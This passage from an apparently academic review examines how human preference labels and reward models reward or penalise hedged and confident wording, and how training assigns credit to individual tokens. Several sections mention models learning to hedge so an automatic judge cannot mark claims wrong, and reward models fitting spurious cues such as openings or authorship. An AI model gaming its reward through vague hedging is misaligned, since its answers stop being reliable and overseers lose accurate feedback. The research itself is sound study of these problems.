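Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record a preference the annotator held before being asked. Some are what they call non-attitudes, answers from annotators who have no real view and respond only because the task requires it, as people sometimes do in opinion polls. Others are what they call constructed preferences, which annotators form on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

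Annotators who rate the same or similar material more than once sometimes give very different scores. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from conversations with language models, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, 29% of ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

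These examples show that ratings can be very unstable, but not how common non-attitudes are among preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% that were non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. They also had to guess why the scores changed. A person who gives "Hi there!" a 10 and then a 100 may not care about greetings but still have a firm view about a wrong travel time.

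Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, though a simpler explanation, does not fully explain the inconsistency. It persists among people who pass attention checks, and it varies with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not predict. They accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse responses are more likely to reflect stable preferences. Their argument is therefore stronger for the hedge, whose value depends on what the reader wants, than for the wrong answer.

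Of the two kinds of answer, only a constructed preference can have a cause in the text. If an annotator happens to notice the hedge and forms a dislike of A on the spot, the hedge caused the choice, although the same person might overlook it next week. An annotator with a true non-attitude would have answered just as arbitrarily whatever the response said, so no span caused the choice. That annotator would still highlight a passage if asked to mark the decisive one.

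Averaging over many annotators can reveal real effects despite arbitrary answers, but those answers make the effects look smaller. Suppose removing a hedge raises the share of people who choose a response by 10 percentage points among those with a view. If half of all annotators choose at random, the overall rise will be only 5 points.

### Repairing the passage and asking again

Researchers can test whether a highlighted error affected annotators' choices by correcting it and repeating the comparison. Suppose most annotators prefer A to B and highlight "25 minutes" in B. A researcher corrects it to "15 minutes", changes nothing else, and asks new annotators to compare A with the corrected B. If a much larger share of them choose B, the error had led some annotators to choose A. New annotators are necessary because the original ones might remember their answers and try to be consistent.

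Some of the new annotators would see a control version of B, in which the researcher edits a passage that nobody highlighted. Suppose 30% choose the original B, 55% choose it with the time corrected, and 33% choose it after the control edit. Correcting the time then raised B's share by 25 percentage points, of which about 3 might have come from editing alone.

Repairing one fault at a time can miss a real cause. If annotators reject B for both its wrong answer and its condescending first sentence, either fault alone may be enough to make it lose. B would then still lose after a researcher repaired only one of them, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing a further version with both repairs would expose this mistake.

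Such a test needs many people. Detecting a 10-point difference when opinion is about evenly split takes roughly 390 judgments per version by the usual statistical standards. If half the annotators choose at random, the difference shrinks to 5 points and the number of judgments needed rises about fourfold. Researchers can afford this for a few carefully written pairs, but not for every highlight in a large dataset.

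Chakrabarty and colleagues came closest to running such a test with people. Twelve of their professional writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs they had not seen before: the original, one edited by a fellow writer, and one edited by a language model. The model rewrote the spans that a writer had edited in half of the paragraphs, and selected the spans itself in the other half.

On average, the writers ranked their colleagues' versions at about 1.5, the model's edits at 1.99 and the originals at 2.5, where 1 is best. The model's average was the same whether a writer or the model had chosen the spans. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that better rewriting would improve automatic editing more than better detection of faults would.

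The result also raises a doubt about the highlights. If the writers' spans were the ones that made the paragraphs worse, repairing them should have helped more than repairing spans chosen by a model. Perhaps the model mostly found the same faults, since its choices overlapped with the writers' almost as well as the writers' overlapped with one another's (a precision of up to 0.46, against 0.57). Or perhaps these paragraphs had so many similar faults that plainer wording improved them almost anywhere. Editing only passages that no writer had touched would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiment didn't test this.

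Researchers could combine this test with blurred text. Two groups would see versions of B that take up the same space and differ only in the final time. Annotators can't see the last line until they uncover it, so its content can't affect whether they do. Researchers could then measure how much the error matters to people who read it by comparing those who uncovered the line in each version. Among annotators who never uncovered the line, the correction should make no difference. If it did, something other than what they read would be affecting the result.

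## How hedged and confident wording changes the faults annotators find

An annotator can read an entire response and still miss an error because the response is worded confidently. In the trip example, the wrong time in Response B follows a confident opening, while the correct time in Response A follows "I may be missing something." If tone changes which errors annotators notice, the faults they mark depend partly on sentences that contain no errors.

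### Hidden instructions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts also told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and others asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer. The annotators never saw these instructions. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the responses for quality, marked errors in them, and rated how assertive they were. The workers marking errors answered yes or no for each type of error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

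The hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made, so the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

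The crowd workers marked the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught only about one in eleven of the faulty assertive responses, compared with just over half of the faulty cautious ones.

Some of that gap comes from how errors were counted. About four people judged each response and the majority decided, so an error that only one of them noticed doesn't appear in the table. If people noticed errors independently and raised no false alarms, the figures would mean that a single reader noticed roughly 18% of the errors in assertive responses, 30% in ordinary ones and 55% in cautious ones, still a threefold difference between assertive and cautious responses.

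The error rates the researchers found themselves are uncertain, because 300 examples spread over five versions of the prompt leave at most about 60 for each. Two of the versions asked for simple or complex language, which made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers marked. The percentages are consistent with 6 faulty responses out of 48 for the cautious version and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that could be chance. Even if the two versions were equally accurate, the crowd workers marked errors three times as often in the cautious one.

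A more serious problem is that the instructions changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it gave a disclaimer about knowing little about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. So the experiment measures the effect of a cautious manner throughout a response, a much bigger change than adding one hedge to an otherwise identical answer.

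The same problem affects the quality scores. Responses that one group rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises the scores or good responses simply seem more assertive. The cautious answer about sloe gin really was worse, because it explained how to make the wrong drink.

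### Responses to the wrong prompt

People might mark more errors in cautious text because hedges prompt them to check, in which case the extra marks should mostly be right. Or hedges might lower their opinion of the whole response, so that they mark its facts as doubtful without checking, in which case many of the extra marks should be false alarms. The totals above can't show which explanation is right, because the crowd workers and the researchers may have marked different responses. Hosking and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could compare the marks response by response.

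Some evidence suggests that a hedge makes people want to check an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on plain openings 86% of the time, on confident ones such as "I'm sure it's" 89% of the time, and on hedged ones less than 10% of the time. An annotator paid by the item may feel the same doubt but not check the answer.

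The best evidence for the other explanation is a test that Hosking and colleagues originally included to catch inattentive annotators. They sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt, so a question about a 300 km trip might be paired with accurate instructions for cleaning an oven. Such a response is irrelevant but no more likely to be false than the model's other responses, and the guidelines told annotators to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said".

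Annotators rated the mismatched response below its partner more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked mismatched responses as irrelevant more often. But they also marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, though neither error depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of a response, which then influences how they judge each type of error.

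Some annotators may have ignored the guideline and used "factually incorrect" to mean that the response didn't answer the question. That is harder to believe of self-contradiction, which concerns only the response itself. The effect also had limits. Mismatched responses got no extra marks for repetition, formatting or refusal, which are easier to see on the page than a false claim. (In the experiment on tone, though, the crowd workers found repetition in only 1.2% of assertive responses and the researchers found it in 10.5%, so even visible faults may not be safe.)

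An error mark on a passage is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in that passage. An annotator who dislikes a response for one reason may, in good faith, report a different fault in a sentence that has nothing wrong with it. In the trip example, someone put off by A's hedge might mark its correct travel time as doubtful. However, a reply on the wrong subject is a far worse flaw than a hedge, and nobody has shown that a single hedge affects later judgments in the same way.

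Checking for specific errors also influences the overall scores people give. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from people who had just checked for errors and people who hadn't. The checkers' scores were more closely tied to almost every type of error. This supports the worry that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, who marked passages before choosing a response, made their choice partly to match their marks.

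### The penalty on expressed doubt

Two accounts differ on how preference labels affect hedged openings. In the first, annotators who judge whole responses choose the hedged ones less often, so training discourages hedges even where doubt is justified. In the second, labels favor caution, so models learn to open with a hedge as a safe habit.

Some of the evidence that annotators penalize hedging comes from reward models. Zhou and colleagues tested one from the open-source project OpenAssistant by scoring short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with a phrase expressing certainty scored 0.82, and replies with a phrase expressing doubt scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply would beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time. It would also beat the confident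 one 96% of the time. The reward model therefore penalized any comment on certainty, especially an expression of doubt, rather than simply favoring confidence.

That model is now old, but newer ones have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested it along with four stronger reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. The paper measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on questions with definite answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, possibly because it had less accuracy to lose. In a separate test on school maths, it did no better than chance.

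On school maths, the top-ranked model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The plain wrong answer "4 hours 25 minutes" would therefore probably score higher than A's hedged but correct answer. When both answers were wrong, the same model scored the plain one higher more than 99% of the time, so it almost never rewarded justified doubt either. In one exception, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time on a set of general knowledge questions with plausible wrong options.

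Fein and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones. Removing it almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer in every model, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

### How much annotators themselves dislike hedges

Reward models show what training produced, which may be stronger than anything in the labels. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets that the OpenAssistant model had learned from, one of them synthetic, for phrases that express doubt or certainty:

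| Wording | In chosen responses | In rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expresses certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Annotators chose about 47% of the responses that expressed doubt and 48% of those that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of wording directly and found that hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. These differences are small compared with a predicted loss rate of 99.7%.

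The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reward model scored very short replies in which the hedge was almost the only difference. In the datasets, a hedge might be one phrase among several hundred words, and the two responses differed in many other ways. People might also have nearly always picked the plain reply if they had been shown the same short pairs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, giving people and reward models the same pairs of responses. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those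 of a strong reward model.

For vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs, and they favored the vague version much more often than people did. But a response can be vague without being hedged, as in the researchers' example, which lists broad benefits of exercise without expressing any doubt. The result still shows that reward models can have preferences that people don't share, so a reward model's large penalty on hedges is weak evidence that annotators dislike them as strongly.

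Some of that dislike may also be reasonable. In tests reported by *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. If an annotator who can't check the facts sees one answer of each kind, and exactly one is right, it would be the unhedged one about 73% of the time, assuming the two answers are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because models may hedge more on difficult questions, where the unhedged answer is also more likely to be wrong. Preferring the unhedged answer would still be a sensible guess.

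Penalising hedges would be a poor rule for training, however. Three quarters of the wrong answers in those tests had no hedge, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would accept most of the errors. Penalising the hedges in the other quarter would remove a weak warning without correcting the errors.

### Caution as a safe habit

Annotators do sometimes reward caution, depending on the subject and on who is judging. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used software to find features that distinguish paired responses, then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of winning, allowing for length. These are some of their results:

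| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
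| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

PRISM's organisers encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and the annotators wanted the model to engage without taking a firm side. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked evasion but wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests. Visitors to LMArena, a public site where people vote on chatbot responses, voted heavily against refusals. These findings are correlations. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the figures don't cover cases like the trip. The HH-RLHF feature also doesn't distinguish hedging from not answering at all.

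Guidelines can also lead annotators to favor caution. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI instructed annotators to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. When two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators were to consider which was more likely to harm the user. On a medical question, that rule could favor an answer that opens by advising the reader to see a doctor.

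If labels favor hedges, reward models can learn to favor them too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen response was usually longer and more hedged. On separate test pairs, the trained model's preferences correlated with the difference in hedging at 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original model. The difference in length may explain some of this increase, since longer responses have room for more hedges.

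Hedging can also be a way to avoid penalties. For *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), researchers trained a model to describe images, with an automatic judge comparing its claims. A caption that calls a coat "red or orange" is harder to mark wrong than one that commits to a colour. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, n − n₀))

where n is the number of ambiguous phrases, n₀ is a free allowance that grows with the caption's length, and c sets how severe the penalty is. Occasional doubt costs nothing, but the reward shrinks with each hedge beyond the allowance. No human annotators were involved, but people who mark false claims and ignore vague ones would create the same incentive.

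Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, seems to have acquired the habit in one of Hosking and colleagues' examples. With no instruction about tone, it answered the sloe gin question by warning that making the drink could be tricky, possibly illegal and perhaps toxic, and it never gave a recipe. However, its standard prompt told it to be safe, so the preference labels may not have caused the warnings. This is also just one answer from a model that has long been out of date.

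### When each account would hold

A simple calculation shows how both accounts could be right. Suppose a hedge always costs a response h points with annotators, because it is wordy or sounds weak. Suppose it also softens the penalty for an error by f points, but only if the annotator notices the error. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, and annotators notice a share c of errors, then hedging gains the model on average

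(1 − p) × c × f − h

With h = 1, f = 4 and annotators who notice every error, hedging raises the model's expected score whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. If they notice only one error in five, the gain from hedging is at most 0.8 points, which is less than the 1-point penalty for hedging, so the model scores best by never hedging.

Hedging should therefore make annotators less likely to prefer a response when they can't or don't check the facts. Crowd workers who miss most of the errors in assertive text are close to that case. It should have the opposite effect when annotators catch mistakes and forgive the ones that came with a warning, or when the subject or the guidelines lead them to value caution for its own sake (a negative h). If f is large and h is close to zero, a model gains by hedging almost everything, including answers that are very likely to be right.

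Developers who grade answers automatically can set the balance between answering and abstaining directly. The scheme in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value r for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so a model scores higher by abstaining when p is below (1 + r) / 2. That threshold is 50% at r = 0 and 75% at r = 0.5. But a hedged answer still counts as an answer, so a grader that checks only the final answer would give A full marks with or without its first clause.

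One model can learn both lessons, because developers often combine datasets and a label doesn't show whether the opening or the ending of a response decided it. Such a model might state trivia flatly and open every medical answer with a caution. Recent behaviour on factual questions fits a penalty for hedging better than a habit of hedging for safety. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and a model that hedged for safety would presumably do so more often. These figures don't show that labels caused the behaviour, though, and they may not apply to contentious or dangerous subjects.

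### The same hedge in a later sentence

Little of this research on whether a response hedges examines where the hedge appears. Fein and colleagues always put the hedge at the start. Zhou and colleagues did the same in their game, but their dataset counts include phrases anywhere in a text. *U-Lens* (2026), which reviews research on how language models express doubt, lists studies of how strong the wording is, whose perspective it takes and how much text it applies to. No published experiment seems to have moved the same hedge from the opening to a later sentence, so the effect of position is untested.

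The position of a hedge may affect how annotators judge a response. Annotators often skip endings, so more of them will see a hedge in the first line. An opening hedge also comes before the facts and could influence how people read them. But a hedge at the end is next to the final answer, so it may cast more doubt on the part that matters most.

The test could use three versions of Response A, with "I may be missing something" at the start, at the end, or left out. Each version would be written once with the correct time and once with a wrong one. Different annotators would compare each of the six responses with the same rival response and mark any errors. Moving the hedge can change what it refers to, since at the end it might seem to cover only the total. A hedge that names its target, such as "I'm not certain of the total", would avoid this.

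The marks would also help explain why hedging matters. If an opening hedge leads people to mark the incorrect time more often but not the correct one, the hedge is making them check. If they mark both times more often, the hedge is lowering their opinion of the whole response. Reward models would be much easier to test, since Fein and colleagues' experiment would need only a second template with the hedge after the answer.

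## Where models learn to place a preference that nobody located

Training has to divide each preference label among the many tokens of two responses. The usual rules can assign some of the blame to words that no annotator objected to, which may partly explain why reward models penalise hedges much more heavily than people seem to.

### How one score reaches every token

In training with a reward model, the score normally arrives only once, at the last token of the finished response. One way to divide it is to use a value estimate, a running forecast of the final score. Write Vₜ for the score expected just before the model writes token t. *OPPO* (2026), which proposes a method of credit assignment for reasoning, gives the ideal credit for that token as

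Aₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

A token gets credit for raising the forecast and blame for lowering it. After the last token the forecast equals the actual score R, so the credits for all the tokens add up to R minus the forecast at the start. Training then moves the model's parameters, θ, in the direction

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability that the model gives this token after the text so far. The term ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make the token more probable. A negative Aₜ reverses that change and makes the token less probable.

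Suppose a correct travel time scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the forecast for the trip question starts at 0.8. In Response B, the forecast might rise to 0.9 by "4.25 hours" and fall to 0 at "25". The working then gets 0.1 credit and the token "25" gets −0.9, so nearly all the blame falls on the error.

This works only if the forecast is good. PPO, long the standard algorithm for training with a reward model, learns its value estimate as it goes, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the resulting credit as finer than that of other methods but approximate. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) considers what happens when the estimates are poor and stay small compared with the final score. The credit is then roughly

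Aₜ ≈ γᵀ⁻ᵗ R

where T is the last position and γ is a discount factor, close to 1, that reduces the credit of tokens further from the end. Most tokens then get credit of the same sign. If B's score is negative, its correct division becomes less probable along with its wrong conversion.

GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, has the model write several responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. It makes no separate forecast for each token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token in a response then gets the same credit. If three of four responses give the correct time, the average is 0.75, and every token of the wrong response gets −0.75 before any rescaling.

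DPO has no reward model, but it treats tokens in a similar way. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β [log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π₀ gives the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the Bradley-Terry curve, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Each training step therefore has the direction

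Δθ ∝ β (1 − σ(m)) [Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁺ₜ | …) − Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁻ₜ | …)]

with the dots standing for the prompt and the preceding tokens. The factor β(1 − σ(m)) is the same for every token in both responses. At the start of training m is 0, so the factor is β/2 for B's "simple", its correct "3.75" and its wrong "25" alike. *GAW-PO* (2026) changes this by giving each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose punishment would probably also damage good responses.

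The same factor doesn't produce the same change for every token, because ∇ log π also varies. If a model gives a token probability p, a small rise in its internal score for that token raises log p at the rate 1 − p. The rate is 0.05 for a token with 95% probability and 0.8 for one with 20%. Training therefore has little immediate effect on words the model was almost certain to write, including errors.

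Training on many pairs also helps locate faults. Correct divisions occur in both preferred and rejected responses, so the training updates on them largely cancel out. Wrong conversions occur mostly in rejected responses, so the penalties for them add up. But penalties also add up for anything else that is more common in rejected responses, such as a confident opening, whether or not annotators minded it.

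### Two explanations for the same label

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 73% of the time. One reward function subtracts 1 if the final time is wrong, and another subtracts 1 if the response opens confidently. Both score A at 0 and B at −1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula both predict that A wins with probability 0.73. Comparing A and B more times therefore cannot show which reward function is right.

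The two rules would train very different models. The ending rule rewards a model for converting decimal hours correctly, however the response opens. The opening rule rewards it for dropping the confident opening, and since the only alternative in the data is A's hedge, the model would learn to write "I may be missing something" and would not be trained to fix the conversion.

A third response can distinguish between the rules. Response C is the same as A except that it ends with "4 hours 25 minutes", so it has a hedged opening and a wrong ending.

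| | Ending rule | Opening rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (hedged, right) | 0 | 0 |
| Score of B (confident, wrong) | −1 | −1 |
| Score of C (hedged, wrong) | −1 | 0 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that A beats C | 0.73 | 0.50 |

About 35 judgments of A against C would usually be enough to tell 73% from 50%. Both faults could also affect the preference. If a wrong ending lowers a response's score by a points and a confident opening lowers it by b, comparing A with B reveals only a + b, while comparing A with C reveals a. A simple reward model that started with both at zero and was trained only on A and B would give them equal values, because training on that pair raises both by the same amount. It would then predict that A beats C 62% of the time. In a real reward model, b might grow faster, since a stock phrase is probably easier to detect than a wrong conversion.

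Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the general conditions under which preference data can reveal differences in reward. One is that chance plays some part in which responses annotators see. A dataset of any size breaks that condition if every hedged response in it is correct and every confident one is wrong.

Robot training has the same problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model can fit all the choices using only colour, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", and train the reward model to account for the preference using features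 related to that reason. When the misleading features changed, the reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as models trained by other methods. An annotator who disliked a response's tone but blamed its arithmetic would mislead this method.

Ties also provide evidence. B and C both give the wrong time, so annotators who care only about the answer should call them equal, but the opening rule predicts that C wins 73% of the time. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, which reduces b. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses ties by how much each would reduce a model's reliance on such misleading features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead uses pairs that differ in one quality that should matter, as A and C do. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand what should matter. If a developer creates ties on the assumption that hedges are irrelevant,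 but annotators dislike them, the training will erase a real preference.

### Training on the first half of each response

If the openings of responses already predict the labels, a reward model may learn little from the endings. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals* by cutting off the ends of responses before training reward models. They built the reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and trained them on three public datasets. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which is the percentage of response pairs in which a reward model scores the better response higher.

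| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 73.91 | 65.96 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 73.27 | 72.16 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 71.94 | 69.71 |
| First 33% | 70.00 | 70.18 | 62.44 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | 63.55 | 55.62 |

Removing the second half of every response did almost no harm with two of the datasets and improved the result with the third. Results with DPO were similar. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a standard set, adjusting for length. The model won 21.45% of these comparisons before training, 24.90% after training on full responses and 25.19% after training on the first halves. After training on only the first quarters, it won 21.13%, slightly less than before training.

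The totals hide large changes in accuracy on particular kinds of task. With Skywork, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% when only the first 40% of each response was kept, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow, reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when the first half was kept. The reasoning gains are odd because solutions usually state their answers near the end, which Qi and colleagues removed. They report only one score per condition, so some of these changes could come from differences between training runs.

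The experiment also can't show that a reward model could learn the preference from first sentences alone. Skywork responses average 527 tokens, so even the first quarter is about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Because the researchers kept a percentage of each response, the longer response in a pair was still longer after the cut. A reward model could therefore learn a preference for length as easily from the halves as from the full responses.

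Such training could miss the reason for a preference, as cutting the trip responses in half shows. Response B would end at "3.75 hours" and Response A at about "3 hours 45 minutes", and both are correct up to there. If annotators had preferred A because of B's wrong ending, the cut would remove that reason but keep the label. The reward model could then link the preference only to what was left, such as the hedge or the way each response shows its working.

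Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for four qualities rated in UltraFeedback. For truthfulness, accuracy was 85% with full responses, 81% with only the first fifth of each response, and 64% with only the first tenth. If false claims occur throughout a response, most of them lie outside the first fifth, so the reward model must often have predicted the truthfulness label from something other than the false claims.

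### What an opening can give away

An opening can predict a label because it reveals which model wrote the response. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to recognise responses from five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program identified the right one 97.1% of the time from the text, and about half the time from the first token alone, compared with 20% by guessing. It could barely distinguish responses from one model run with different settings.

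Suppose a dataset pairs responses from a strong model and a weak one, the strong model wins 80% of the pairs, and the first few words reveal which model wrote which response in 90% of them. A reward model that reads only those words can then predict 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), even if all the weak model's losses were due to errors at the end of its responses. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some real datasets are even easier to exploit. When GPT-4o had written all the preferred responses and a smaller model all the rejected ones, a very simple classifier separated them almost perfectly. When one model had written both, the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped much more.

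Authorship can't explain most of the Skywork result, however. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the pairs came from. (Qi and colleagues used a slightly later version of the dataset, so its proportions may differ a little.)

| Part of Skywork | Pairs | Share | Who wrote the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | One Llama model per pair | ArmoRM, a reward model |
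| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People and six models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Eight models | People |

In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the same model wrote both responses, so the opening couldn't reveal which response came from a stronger model. But a reward model chose the winners of those pairs. Qi and colleagues call the Skywork labels "human-annotated", although people supplied at most 17% of them. The result mainly shows that the first half of a response predicts another reward model's score, not a person's preference.

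Even the 17% includes few direct comparisons. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response, and Liu and colleagues treated the one with the higher helpfulness score as preferred. They built the WildGuardMix pairs by a rule, marking refusals of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones as preferred. The deciding difference in those pairs is often in the opening, since a refusal usually begins by refusing. This fits the safety results, where accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 80.3% when a quarter of each Skywork response remained.

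The other two datasets are no closer to human judgment. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI system. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in a larger collection related to the RLHFlow data.

The best evidence about people comes from Qi and colleagues' test on SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences. Accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 70.6% with the first halves and 67.1% with the first quarters, so the pattern doesn't depend on AI-written text or AI labels. But the opening of a human response can also hint at the quality of the rest, since a knowledgeable writer may begin differently from a careless one. The length problem applies here too, and annotators who stop reading early would also produce labels that the openings predict.

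*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to testing whether openings matter in themselves. The researchers cut preferred and rejected responses at various points, had one model complete all of them, and scored the results with a reward model. Responses built on preferred openings scored higher, even when the opening was very short. Longer openings widened the gap, but by less and less. Since the same model wrote all the new endings, differences between the original endings can't explain the gap. Better openings may lead to better answers, but the score covered the opening as well as the new ending, so a reward model that gave certain openings higher scores regardless of what followed would produce the same gap.

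Researchers could test whether annotators object to an opening by swapping the first sentences of two responses and asking new annotators to choose. If the new annotators still preferred the response with the same remaining text, the opening was only a sign of what the original annotators disliked in the rest. Many responses would need small edits to read naturally after the swap, and making similar edits to an unswapped pair would show how much the edits affect the choice.

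### Why training changes openings most

Training also tends to change the start of a model's responses more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a model trained with DPO on general preferences. Its next-token probabilities differed most from the earlier model's at the start of a response, and less as the response went on.

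Lyu, Cai and colleagues later gave a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). They showed that the gradients of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning include the term 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token, so they shrink at late tokens that the earlier text already makes highly predictable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens also receive stronger signals because they influence every later prediction, and that this applies to training with a reward model too.

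The explanation applies to predictable tokens, and late errors are not always predictable. After "The trip takes 4 hours", a model might give "15" and "25" similar probabilities, and then the gradient at that token is large even though it comes at the end. If the model gives "25" nearly all the probability because it treats 4.25 hours as 4 hours 25 minutes, the gradient is small and training will correct the error slowly.

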